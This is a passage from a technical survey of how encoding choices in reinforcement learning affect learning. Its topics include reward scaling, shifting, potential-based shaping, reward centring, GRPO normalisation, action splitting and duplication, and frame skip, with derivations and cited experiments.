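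Independent designers would write different code as well as use different seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 implementations, which varied the network type, initial weights, learning-rate schedule and other details. They discarded eleven because the agents played badly even with their own partners. The remaining eleven had eight seeds each. Pairs of agents from different implementations scored 4.85 on average, compared with 4.89 for pairs from the same implementation, a difference well within the margin of error. Comparing agents from different seeds therefore seems to be enough for this game and algorithm.

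Some games have no option that stands out as the tenth lever does. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five interchangeable cards. Other-Play removes habits such as "always pick green" but gives the agents no other way to coordinate, so they choose at random and match only one time in five. The researchers gave each agent a map of where its partner's network was directing its attention, and trained the agents to focus on the same objects. This produced the highest cross-play scores of the methods they compared, both in the card game and in two larger environments. The method works because the program translates each attention map from one agent's encoding into the other's, which lets the agents point out objects to each other without shared names for them.

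The most recent results concern agents built on language models, which get a description of the game instead of training in it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested such agents on nine small coordination tasks. In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is by switching a light on or off. The players gain 10 points if the second player guesses correctly and lose 10 if the guess is wrong. The first player can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. The rules don't specify whether "on" means cat or dog, so revealing is the best choice for strangers.

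Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each model, in its reasoning, called its own reading the usual or natural one. Renaming the signals changed how often some models chose to reveal the animal. When instructed to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, the models consistently took the guaranteed 5. This instruction is close to the idea of Other-Play. It made the models too cautious in tasks where the players had to form a convention as they went along, and they kept choosing the safe option.

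## Changing the reward numbers while keeping the best policy

Renaming leaves the rewards unchanged. A programmer can also keep the names and change the rewards, for example by counting a win as 100 points instead of 1. A trained agent normally receives no rewards, so this change cannot affect its behaviour at test time unless the agent is a language model that reads the payoffs in its prompt. Any other effect would come from training with the changed rewards.

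Scaling multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, shifting adds a constant b to each, and shaping adds a bonus that depends on the states the agent leaves and enters. In a task that never ends, none of these changes the ranking of policies, provided the shaping bonus has the right form. They can still affect learning, often because the learner's initial estimates stay the same while the rewards change.

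### Scaling

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies every policy's return by c. If Q-learning starts from a table of zeros, its entries also stay exactly c times as large as they would have been. Write Q for the original learner's table and Q′ for that of the learner with scaled rewards, and suppose that Q′ = cQ before some update. On the same experience, the second learner's new entry is

Q′(s, a) + α [ cr + γ max Q′(s′, ·) − Q′(s, a) ] = c ( Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ] ),

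so the relation still holds afterwards. Epsilon-greedy choice depends only on which entry is largest, so both learners act alike. With the same seed they even make the same choices step by step, which renaming does not guarantee.

The argument requires a table of zeros because zero is the only number that scaling doesn't change. If every entry starts at some other value q, the learner with scaled rewards behaves like one with the original rewards that starts at q/c. In the three-cell corridor, the actions in L and M are worth between about 0.77 and 0.98. Starting at 1 is therefore optimistic, because untried actions look better than they are, which encourages the agent to try them. If the programmer multiplies the reward by ten but leaves the starting value at 1, the agent behaves as if it had started at 0.1 in the original corridor. The initial estimates are then too low to encourage it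 to try new actions.

Softmax choice is sensitive to scale even from a table of zeros. The weight it gives each action becomes

exp(cQ(s, a)/τ) = exp(Q(s, a)/(τ/c)),

so scaling the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c. In the earlier example with entries of 5 and 3 at temperature 1, scaling by ten all but stopped exploration. Scaling by 0.1 does the opposite: the chance of picking the better action falls from 88% to 55%, little better than a coin toss. Multiplying the temperature by 0.1 as well restores the 88%. A temperature reported without the scale of the rewards therefore says little about how much an agent explored.

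The same holds for the entropy bonus in policy-gradient methods. Let J be the expected return, H the entropy and λ the bonus's weight. Maximising cJ + λH is the same as maximising J + (λ/c)H, so the entropy weight at which separately trained teammates settle on one policy grows in proportion to the payoffs.

### Shifting in a task without end

Adding b to every reward adds the same amount, b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), to the return of every policy, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

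A Q-learner that starts from zeros does notice the shift, however. Compare it with a second learner that gets the original rewards but starts with every entry lowered by k. Suppose that at some point the first learner's table is still higher than the second's by exactly k everywhere. If Q is the second learner's table, the first learner's next error, the bracket in the update rule, is

r + b + γ( max Q(s′, ·) + k ) − ( Q(s, a) + k ) = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) + b − (1 − γ)k.

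The last two terms cancel because (1 − γ)k = b, so both learners make the same correction and the gap remains k. Epsilon-greedy and softmax choice depend only on differences between values in the same row, so the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities. Adding b to every reward therefore has the same effect as lowering the initial values in the original task by b/(1 − γ).

Subtracting 5 from the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives 0, −2, −4 and −5. With γ = 0.9, b/(1 − γ) is −50, so a learner that starts from zeros with the new payoffs behaves like one that starts at +50 with the old ones. That is the highest value attainable in the original game, where receiving 5 in every round is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. A learner that starts from zeros with the original payoffs starts at the lowest attainable value.

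For example, against an opponent who always cooperates, cooperating pays 3 and defecting pays 5. Suppose α = 0.1 and the learner cooperates first. With the original payoffs, the entry for cooperation rises to 0.3 while the entry for defection is still zero, so the learner keeps cooperating. If the entry for cooperation settles at its long-run value of 30, the entry for defection overtakes it only after 27 exploratory defections, which take about 540 rounds on average with ε = 0.1. With the shifted payoffs, the first cooperation pays −2 and its entry falls to −0.2. Unless it explores, the learner defects in the next round, receives 0, and has found the best action.

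In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding a constant to every reward in a queueing task. Jobs of four priorities arrive at a set of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. The reward for accepting a job is 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, and the reward for rejecting it is 0. They trained tabular Q-learning on five versions of the task, adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and subtracted the constant before comparing the results. The learning curves differed substantially, although the ranking of policies is the same in all five versions.

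### Shifting when episodes end

Many tasks stop when the agent reaches a goal or fails. In an episode of T steps, adding b to every reward adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return, or bT if there is no discounting. If the agent's behaviour affects T, a positive b favours policies that prolong the episode and a negative b favours policies that end it sooner.

Naik and colleagues describe a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The best policy is to get there as fast as possible. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so every policy is equally good. Adding 2 gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

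Smaller shifts can have the same result. Suppose an episode in the corridor ends when the agent enters R, and the programmer adds b = 0.2 to the reward for every step. Heading right from M is then worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, while always moving left, and so never entering R, is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The best policy changes once b exceeds 1/9, where the reward of 1 + b for entering R equals the 10b for staying away.

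If the agent instead stayed in R and kept collecting 0.2 per step, the shift would be harmless, because the bonus would continue after the goal. A program that ends the episode at the goal implicitly sets all later rewards to zero, and the shift does not change them. Adding b/(1 − γ) instead of b to the last step's reward makes up for the missing bonuses and restores the original ranking.

### Potential-based shaping

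When rewards are rare, an agent may take a long time to find one. Programmers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. If they choose these bonuses carelessly, the agent may collect them and neglect the task. Suppose each move from L to M in the corridor earns an extra reward of 0.5. Starting from M, moving back and forth between L and M forever is then worth about 1.87, while entering R is still worth 0.976.

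Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution in 1999. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, with Φ = 0 for states that end the episode. Define the bonus for moving from s to s′ as

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem states that adding F to the rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the environment's transition probabilities and original rewards.

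To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses over the first n steps of a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ[ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the episode ends at sₙ, then Φ(sₙ) = 0. If it never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero because Φ takes only finitely many values. So the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) in both cases, whatever the agent did. The shaped Q-value of any policy is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in s, so it doesn't change which actions are best.

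In the corridor, setting Φ(M) = 0.5 and Φ(L) = Φ(R) = 0 turns the harmful bonus into a safe one. Moving from L to M now earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Moving back subtracts 0.5 one step later, which discounts to 0.45, so the round trip gains nothing. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) gives another explanation, which is that if the shaping bonuses were the only rewards, all policies would be equally good.

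Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) summarises it as showing that potential-based shaping is the only additive change that preserves the best policies under arbitrary transition probabilities. Roughly, if a bonus does not have this form, two runs from the same state can collect different total bonuses. An environment could then be designed in which the agent chooses between those runs and the original rewards slightly favour the one with the smaller total bonus, so that adding the bonus reverses the choice.

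Shifting is a special case of shaping, as Skalse (2025) notes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on inferring rewards from behaviour. If Φ is −b/(1 − γ) in every state, then F is always b. This also explains why shifting causes trouble when episodes end. Φ must be zero where an episode ends, so it cannot be constant, and a plain shift is no longer potential-based. The correct bonus for the last step is 0 + b/(1 − γ), the same final bonus as before.

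### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a tabular Q-learner can get any benefit of shaping from a different starting table instead. A learner that receives shaped rewards and starts from a table Q₀ is equivalent to one that receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

The proof has the same form as the one for shifting. Suppose the second table still exceeds the first by Φ(s) in every row s. With Q as the first learner's table, its error is

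r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's error is

r + γ( max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′) ) − ( Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ).

The two are equal, so the same experience changes both tables by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. Within each row, the second table is the first plus a constant. Any rule that depends only on differences between the entries in a row, such as epsilon-greedy or softmax, therefore gives both learners the same probabilities for their next action.

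With tables, two learners don't have to be given the same samples for training to produce the same distribution of agents, because every sequence of experiences has the same probability for both. The proof uses the same kind of induction as for renaming. This makes the equivalence less restrictive than *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) suggests when it calls the conditions unrealistically strict for requiring learners to see the same sequence of samples. The argument also covers several learners in a game, if each one's starting table offsets its own shaping.

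The conditions fail for other kinds of learner. A programmer cannot easily set a neural network's initial outputs to a chosen function of the state, so shaping may be a more practical way to give a hint. Wiewiora expected shaping to remain useful in continuous state spaces for a similar reason. The 2025 paper also cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of the environment.

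For tabular learners, the equivalence shows that a potential can slow learning even though it preserves the best policy. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time an agent takes to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. A shaped learner that starts from zeros effectively starts from Φ, so the potential determines which case applies.

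This problem remains even with a perfect potential, where Φ(s) is the true value of s under the best policy. After shaping, every best action is worth 0 and every other action is worth less. A learner that starts from zeros lowers the entries of bad actions as it tries them, but a best action's entry stays at 0, tied with all the untried actions, so the learner keeps trying those. If the table starts slightly below zero, a best action's entry rises above the others the first time the learner takes it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and found that convergence speed depended on the initial values, and that slightly pessimistic values solved the problem with zeros.

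### Which rewards share their best policies

The converse of Ng and colleagues' theorem is about bonuses that are safe in every environment. If the transition probabilities are known and fixed, many more changes are safe. Skalse's thesis sorts them by how much of the original reward function's meaning they preserve. One building block, redistribution, moves reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

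| What the two reward functions share | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Expected return of every policy | Redistribution, and shaping whose potential averages zero over the starting states |
| Ranking of all policies | Redistribution, any potential-based shaping, positive scaling |
| Ranking of all lotteries over runs from the same state | Potential-based shaping, positive scaling |
| Set of best policies | Any optimum-preserving change |

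The changes listed in each row are the only ones that qualify. The proof for the ranking of all policies uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards, with each transition's reward weighted by the discounted expected number of times the transition occurs under the policy. Two reward functions can rank all policies alike only if the expected return under one is a positive multiple of the expected return under the other, plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple, shaping accounts for the constant, and redistribution accounts for differences in reward that do not affect the weighted sum.

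These classes are large. A reward function for the corridor consists of 18 numbers, one for each combination of cell, action and next cell. Redistribution can vary them in 12 independent ways and shaping in another three. That leaves only three numbers that affect the ranking of policies, and multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

Skalse proves that if a change to the rewards keeps the best policy but alters the ranking of policies, it must reverse the order of at least one pair, so that one policy is strictly better under the old rewards and the other is strictly better under the new ones. This excludes reward functions under which all policies are equally good. As in the three-button example, the reversal matters only to a learner that stops short of the best policy.

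Learning can differ even when the ranking of all policies stays the same. Suppose a one-step task has two actions. The first leads to one of two equally likely outcomes, each with a reward of 1, and the second always gives 0.9. Redistribution can change the first action's rewards to 2 and 0. With α = 0.5, a single reward of 0 then lowers that action's estimated value from 1 to 0.5, and a greedy learner that has already valued the second action at 0.9 switches to it. In the original encoding, the first action's reward is always 1, so its estimate stays at 1.

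Redistribution is also safe only for the transition probabilities it was built for. If the first outcome later becomes 90% likely, the risky version of the action has an average reward of 1.8, while the steady version's is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose transition probabilities change, a redistribution that was harmless before the change can produce any average rewards afterwards. Two encodings that are equivalent in the training environment may therefore have different best policies in a modified test environment.

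### Neural networks and the size of rewards

A network's initial outputs are usually small random numbers rather than zeros, and they do not scale with the rewards. Scaling the rewards therefore changes the size of the initial errors relative to the values the network has to learn. It also changes the size of the gradients. Optimisers such as Adam compensate for much of this by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient, but a limit on the size of gradients or errors stays fixed when the rewards are scaled.

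By 2017, several research groups had multiplied rewards by a constant, often 0.1, to improve DDPG's results. DDPG trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to output the action with the highest estimate, which suits continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) tested the practice on simulated robots. The multiplier often had a large effect, but the results were inconsistent across environments and multipliers. On HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01.

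Layer normalisation, which standardises the activations within each layer of a network, changed how the multiplier affected the results. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the multiplier's effect comes from deep networks and gradient-based training. They used five seeds per setting and the software of the time, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. More broadly, they complained that the reward scale is an arbitrary property of the environment. In HumanoidStandup, for example, rewards can reach the millions.

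An early remedy for Atari games was to replace each reward with its sign (−1, 0 or 1). This makes the size of the rewards predictable but can change the best policy. If one target is worth 10 points and another is worth 1, an agent trained on signs gets the same reward for hitting either.

PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, adapts to the scale instead. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network is supposed to predict, and trains the network on the normalised values (target − μ)/σ. Updating these statistics to μ′ and σ′ would alter the meaning of everything the network has learned. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights w and the constant d of the last layer at the same moment:

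w′ = σw/σ′ and d′ = (σd + μ − μ′)/σ′.

For any input x to that layer, σ′(w′x + d′) + μ′ then equals σ(wx + d) + μ, so the prediction in the original units stays the same. Once μ and σ have settled, normalisation cancels any affine change in the targets, so the network receives the same normalised targets in both encodings. Until then, the encodings can lead to different behaviour.

DreamerV3, an algorithm that Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on imagined runs. It compresses large numbers with the function

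symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(1 + |x|),

which turns 1 into 0.69, 100 into 4.6 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. The network predicts values on this compressed scale, and the program converts the predictions back before using them. The compression does not make the algorithm invariant to scaling, but it keeps the targets within a range that one set of training settings can handle. For its policy updates, DreamerV3 also divides returns by a running estimate of their spread, though never by less than 1. Doubling large rewards therefore makes little difference to these updates, while halving small ones weakens them relative to the entropy bonus.

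### Reward centring

Shifts cause a different difficulty for networks. In a task without end, the value of a state is approximately

v(s) = ρ/(1 − γ) + h(s),

where ρ is the policy's average reward per step and h(s) measures how much better or worse than average it is to be in s. Only h helps the agent choose between actions. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three states, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B pays 3 and the other moves pay nothing. With γ = 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the common offset of 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. An error of 2% in the large values would be enough to hide the differences.

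Adding b to every reward raises the offset by b/(1 − γ) and does not change h. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested a large shift by adding 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks with no fixed end. They trained DDPG, two of its relatives (TD3 and SAC) and PPO ten times on each task for 3 million steps. After subtracting the 100, they measured each agent's gain over a random policy and compared it with the gain from training on the original rewards.

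Performance fell in almost all of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, often severely. On one version of Humanoid, in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, PPO lost 46% of its gain over the random policy. DDPG, TD3 and SAC performed worse than that policy.

With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 100 to every reward raises all values by 10,000, while the network's outputs start near zero. By analogy with the table, this is an extremely pessimistic start. Subtracting 100 gives an extremely optimistic one, but Wan and colleagues report similar results for it. If exploration were the whole explanation, the two shifts should have had opposite effects. The similar damage suggests that the main problem is approximation, because the network has to learn a huge constant before it can resolve the small differences that matter.

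Reward centring removes most of this constant. The program keeps an estimate ρ̂ of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward. The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards, but if the agent learns about one policy while following another, this measures the wrong policy. Naik and colleagues therefore update the estimate with the learner's own error:

δ = r − ρ̂ + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),
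Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ,
ρ̂ ← ρ̂ + ηαδ,

where η sets how fast the estimate adapts. If rewards are consistently higher than expected, δ is positive on average and ρ̂ rises until it has absorbed most of the excess. In the queueing task with γ = 0.99, centring reduced the typical size of the learned values from 268 to 0.42. The five shifted versions then produced similar learning curves.

Wan and colleagues found that centring made all four robot-control algorithms insensitive to the shift of 100. In the original encoding, it also improved average performance over the 15 tasks by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's figure comes almost entirely from one task, Swimmer, where performance rose more than twentyfold. The average improvement for its other 14 tasks is 7%. Centring therefore often helps modestly in an ordinary encoding, but it protects substantially against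 a large shift.

Centring is unsuitable for tasks whose episodes vary in length, because subtracting the average reward is itself a shift. In the grid where every step gives a reward of −1, centring would turn all rewards into zeros, so every policy would earn the same return whether or not it reached the goal.

### Group normalisation in language-model training

Reinforcement learning is also a standard way to train language models to solve problems. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a policy-gradient method that needs no value network. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a grading program or another model gives each one a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for answer i,

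Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. It makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

This formula cancels every affine change. If each reward r becomes ar + b, with a > 0, the mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so

(arᵢ + b − am − b)/(aσ) = (rᵢ − m)/σ.

Suppose one of four answers is correct. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Rewards of 10 and −10 give the same advantages. The two encodings therefore lead to the same updates, apart from a tiny difference caused by the constant that programs add to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The constants a and b can differ from question to question, so adding the same bonus to every answer to a hard question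 has no effect.

Changes that preserve only the order of the rewards do not cancel. Three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the best answer's reward rises from 2 to 10, the advantages become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. The ranking is the same, but the algorithm now discourages the middle answer instead of leaving it alone. Rescaling one part of a combined reward has a similar effect. If the reward is the sum of marks for correctness and layout, doubling only the layout mark is not an affine change of the total.

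Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much each question counts. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each of two questions and gets one right on the first question and four right on the second. If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing, the absolute advantages for the first question add up to 44% of those for the second. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 66%. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues objected to the extra weight this gives very hard and very easy questions. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

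Without the division, a shift still cancels because it raises the mean as much as each reward, but scaling doesn't cancel. Multiplying all rewards by a multiplies all advantages by a. With plain gradient ascent, this is equivalent to a higher learning rate, and Adam would largely compensate for it if the reward term were the only one in the objective. But training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and multiplying the rewards by a then shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as dividing the penalty's weight by a.

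Adam cannot correct for reward scales that differ between questions in the same training data. If maths answers earn 0 or 1 and programming answers earn between 0 and 100, the programming questions have advantages up to a hundred times larger and dominate the shared updates. The original GRPO formula would put the advantages for both kinds of question on the same scale.

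## Splitting moves, copying actions and changing the time step

A programmer can also change how many decisions a choice takes, how many actions have the same effect, and how often the agent acts. These changes alter the environment's structure, so the new encoding is not isomorphic to the old one, and even an equivariant learning algorithm may treat the two differently. Game theorists have studied since the 1950s which structural changes leave a game essentially the same.

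### Game trees with the same outcomes

A game tree shows the moves of a game in order. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, give a small example with one player and three outcomes, z₁, z₂ and z₃:

```
One choice          Two choices

start -- x --> z1   start -- x --> z1
      -- a --> z2         -- y --> next -- a --> z2
      -- b --> z3                       -- b --> z3
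```

A strategy specifies an action for every point where the player might move, so the second tree has four strategies: x with a, x with b, y with a, and y with b. The first two lead to z₁, because a player who chooses x never reaches the next choice. Merging them leaves three plans, one for each outcome, as in the first tree. Battigalli and colleagues call two trees behaviourally equivalent if, after this merging, the players have the same plans and each combination of plans leads to the same outcome, ignoring differences in names.

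In 1952 Thompson described four transformations of game trees:

- Coalescing moves turns two successive choices by one player into a single choice, as in the example. The reverse splits a choice.
- Interchanging simultaneous moves swaps the order of two players' moves when neither sees the other's.
- Adding a superfluous move inserts a choice that has no effect on the result.
- Inflation and deflation separate or merge situations that a player can distinguish only by remembering their own earlier moves.

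Thompson proved that these transformations connect two finite games exactly when the games have the same reduced normal form, the payoff table left after merging strategies that always give the same payoffs. Elmes and Reny pointed out in 1994 that inflation and deflation can make players forget what they did. They showed that a modified version of the superfluous move makes inflation and deflation unnecessary.

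Behavioural equivalence is stricter than sharing a reduced normal form. Battigalli and colleagues proved that coalescing and interchanging, with their inverses, are enough to turn any game tree into any other that is behaviourally equivalent to it. The theorem covers finite games without chance moves in which players remember everything they knew and did.

Interchanging moves matters when a program makes players move in turn. The Prisoner's Dilemma stays the same game if the program hides the first player's move from the second. If the second player observes that move, they have four policies for the round instead of two, including copying the first player. Against a copier, the first player gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

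### Splitting one choice into two

Coalescing preserves the outcome of every plan, so it is an exact reduction in Garrido-Merchán's sense as long as rewards are undiscounted. Learning can still differ. A learner with no initial preference takes each action in the first tree with probability 1/3, but in the second tree it reaches z₁ with probability 1/2 and the other two outcomes with probability 1/4 each. The effect is larger in longer chains. If a programmer turns a choice among ten actions into nine successive yes-or-no choices, the last two actions each start with probability 1/512 instead of 1/10.

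The correction is to choose each branch with probability proportional to the number of final actions it leads to. Here y should have probability 2/3. A softmax policy at temperature 1 achieves this if y's initial score is higher than x's by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Epsilon-greedy choice needs a different correction. With ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers z₂ reaches it 93.3% of the time in the first tree. In the second, it must take its preferred action at both moves, each with probability 0.95, so it reaches z₂ about 90.3% of the time. To restore the original behaviour, the program can decide once, before the first move, whether to explore, and if so pick one of the three plans at random.

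Splitting also delays Q-learning's updates. Suppose reaching z₃ gives a reward of 1, the table starts at zero, α = 0.1 and there is no discount. After two visits to z₃, the entry for b in the first tree is 0.19. In the second tree, the entry for y is only 0.01, because the reward reaches y only through the entry for b. Updating y directly with the final reward removes the delay, but y's value then also reflects the agent's exploratory choices between a and b.

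The effect on an entropy bonus depends on how the algorithm counts entropy. A uniform choice among three actions has entropy ln 3, or about 1.10. In the split version of that policy, the first choice has probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and entropy 0.64. The second has entropy 0.69 and occurs two-thirds of the time, so the total is again

0.64 + ⅔ × 0.69 = 1.10.

SAC, which counts future entropy as part of the return, therefore has the same best policy in both trees if the extra move adds no discount. A typical PPO program instead averages the entropy over the states the agent visited. This pushes each choice separately towards equal probabilities, and so pushes the three outcomes towards 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

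The extra step also changes the discounting. Against a tit-for-tat opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, alternating is the best policy if the discount factor per round is below 2/3, and always cooperating is best if it is higher. If a program splits every round into two steps and keeps γ = 0.8 per step, the discount per round becomes 0.8² = 0.64, and alternating becomes the best policy. Using √0.8, or about 0.894, per step restores the original ranking. If the program splits only some choices, it should apply no discount to the inserted moves. Any limit on steps per episode also needs adjusting.

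### Actions with several parts

Many actions have several parts, such as steering and braking. If an action has three parts with ten settings each, a policy can choose among all 1,000 combinations at once or choose one part at a time from ten settings. The split is exact if the policy is autoregressive, meaning that it chooses the parts in order and takes the earlier ones as input, because it can then represent any distribution over the 1,000 combinations.

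A policy that chooses the parts of an action independently cannot coordinate its random choices. If it randomly picks one of two targets to aim at, with equal probability, and independently picks which one to fire at, half its shots go to the wrong target. It can still represent every fixed combination, so the best policy remains available, but the agent explores differently while learning.

*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) compared such designs in 220 configurations, combining DQN, PPO and SAC with discrete, continuous and mixed actions in four environments. Autoregressive policies performed best overall but needed more computation. How the action was divided affected performance more than whether its parts were discrete or continuous. With discrete actions, PPO improved substantially when each part of the action received its own share of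 the credit for the reward.

Replacing a continuous action with a set of bins only approximates it. Eleven evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 are 0.2 apart, so the nearest one can be off by up to 0.1. *RN-D* (Bian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that bins can still make learning easier because they reduce the noise in policy gradients. The usual continuous policy draws actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a constant return of 1, the variance of the gradient with respect to the distribution's mean is 1/σ², which is 100 at σ = 0.1. For a softmax over eleven bins, the total variance of the gradient with respect to the logits is at most 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91. These variances are for different parameters, so their ratio does not measure how much faster learning will be.

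In experiments with PPO and two related algorithms, Bian and colleagues' agents learned faster and performed better than standard agents at simulated walking and object handling. Their agents also used a different policy network architecture, so the bins may not account for all of the improvement.

### Copying actions

Suppose a grid agent can move up, down, left and right, and a programmer adds more actions that also move it right. Merging the copies is an MDP homomorphism, so adding them doesn't change the best possible return. But with n versions of "right", a uniform policy moves right with probability n/(n + 3), which is 25% for one version and 92% for 35.

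In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) tested this encoding in a grid of four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and had 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. As the number of copies grew, SAC stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal.

The entropy bonus makes the bias persist after the agent has learned accurate values. With bonus weight λ, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Replacing an action with n identical copies multiplies its total weight by n, which has the same effect as raising its value by λ ln n. For example, if λ = 0.2 and actions A and B are worth 1 and 0.8, the policy chooses A 73% of the time. With five copies of B, it chooses A only 35% of the time.

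The usual bonus for taking action a is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the action's probability in state s. Baram and colleagues correct for copied actions by replacing this probability with the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state. In the example, A's probability returns to 73%.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that an entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. This allows another correction, in which the programmer replaces the uniform distribution with one that gives A probability 1/2 and each copy of B probability 1/10. Both corrections require knowing which actions are copies.

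Baram and colleagues identify copies with a model that, given the states before and after an action, predicts which action the agent took. If transitions are deterministic and several actions could explain the same change of state, those actions are copies. Their version of Q-learning stores each experience under all of them, so the agent learns about every copy by trying one. They tested it on Atari games where the actions were all two-move sequences, many of them redundant. It performed as well as or better than DQN, which in several games gained nothing from the longer actions. The correction to SAC helped in simulated robot tasks with rare rewards and made little difference when rewards were frequent.

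Their criterion compares next states but not rewards. If two actions lead to the same state with different rewards, merging them is not exact, because storing one action's reward under the other gives the learner false data.

### Frame skip

Reinforcement-learning programs for video games often use frame skip, which repeats each chosen action for k frames. The resulting environment is not equivalent to the original, because the agent can no longer change its action during those k frames. With correct discounting, frame skip can lower the best attainable return but never raise it.

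Repeating actions can still help learning by making exploration less erratic. An agent that chooses left or right at random on every frame typically ends up 10 squares from its start after 100 frames. If it holds each choice for four frames, it typically ends up 20 squares away. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that repeated actions broadened exploration in a 51-by-51 grid. The best number of repeats depends on the environment, and *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024) warns that a poor choice can make control unstable.

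Frame skip also requires a new discount factor. With γ = 0.99 per decision, a reward 400 frames away has a weight of 0.018 without frame skip and 0.37 with k = 4. Using γ⁴, or about 0.961, per decision and discounting rewards within each skip by γ per frame restores the original weights.

A similar rule is to fix the agent's horizon in physical time. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) describes a PPO controller for a simulated engine whose discount factor satisfies

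1/(1 − γ) = T/δ,

where T is the horizon and δ is the time between decisions. With T = 10, γ is 0.9 for δ = 1 and 0.99 for δ = 0.1. This led to better training than a fixed γ.

### Shorter time steps

Shortening the time step should help in principle, since the agent can react sooner and can still imitate a slower policy by repeating its actions. But Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that Q-values lose their information about actions as the step shrinks. Let γ be the discount factor per second and r the reward per second, so that a step of δ seconds has discount factor γ^δ and reward rδ. Then

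Q(s, a) = r(s, a)δ + γ^δ V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. In a smooth environment, the state changes by an amount proportional to δ, and so does its value. The Q-value is therefore

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δA(s, a),

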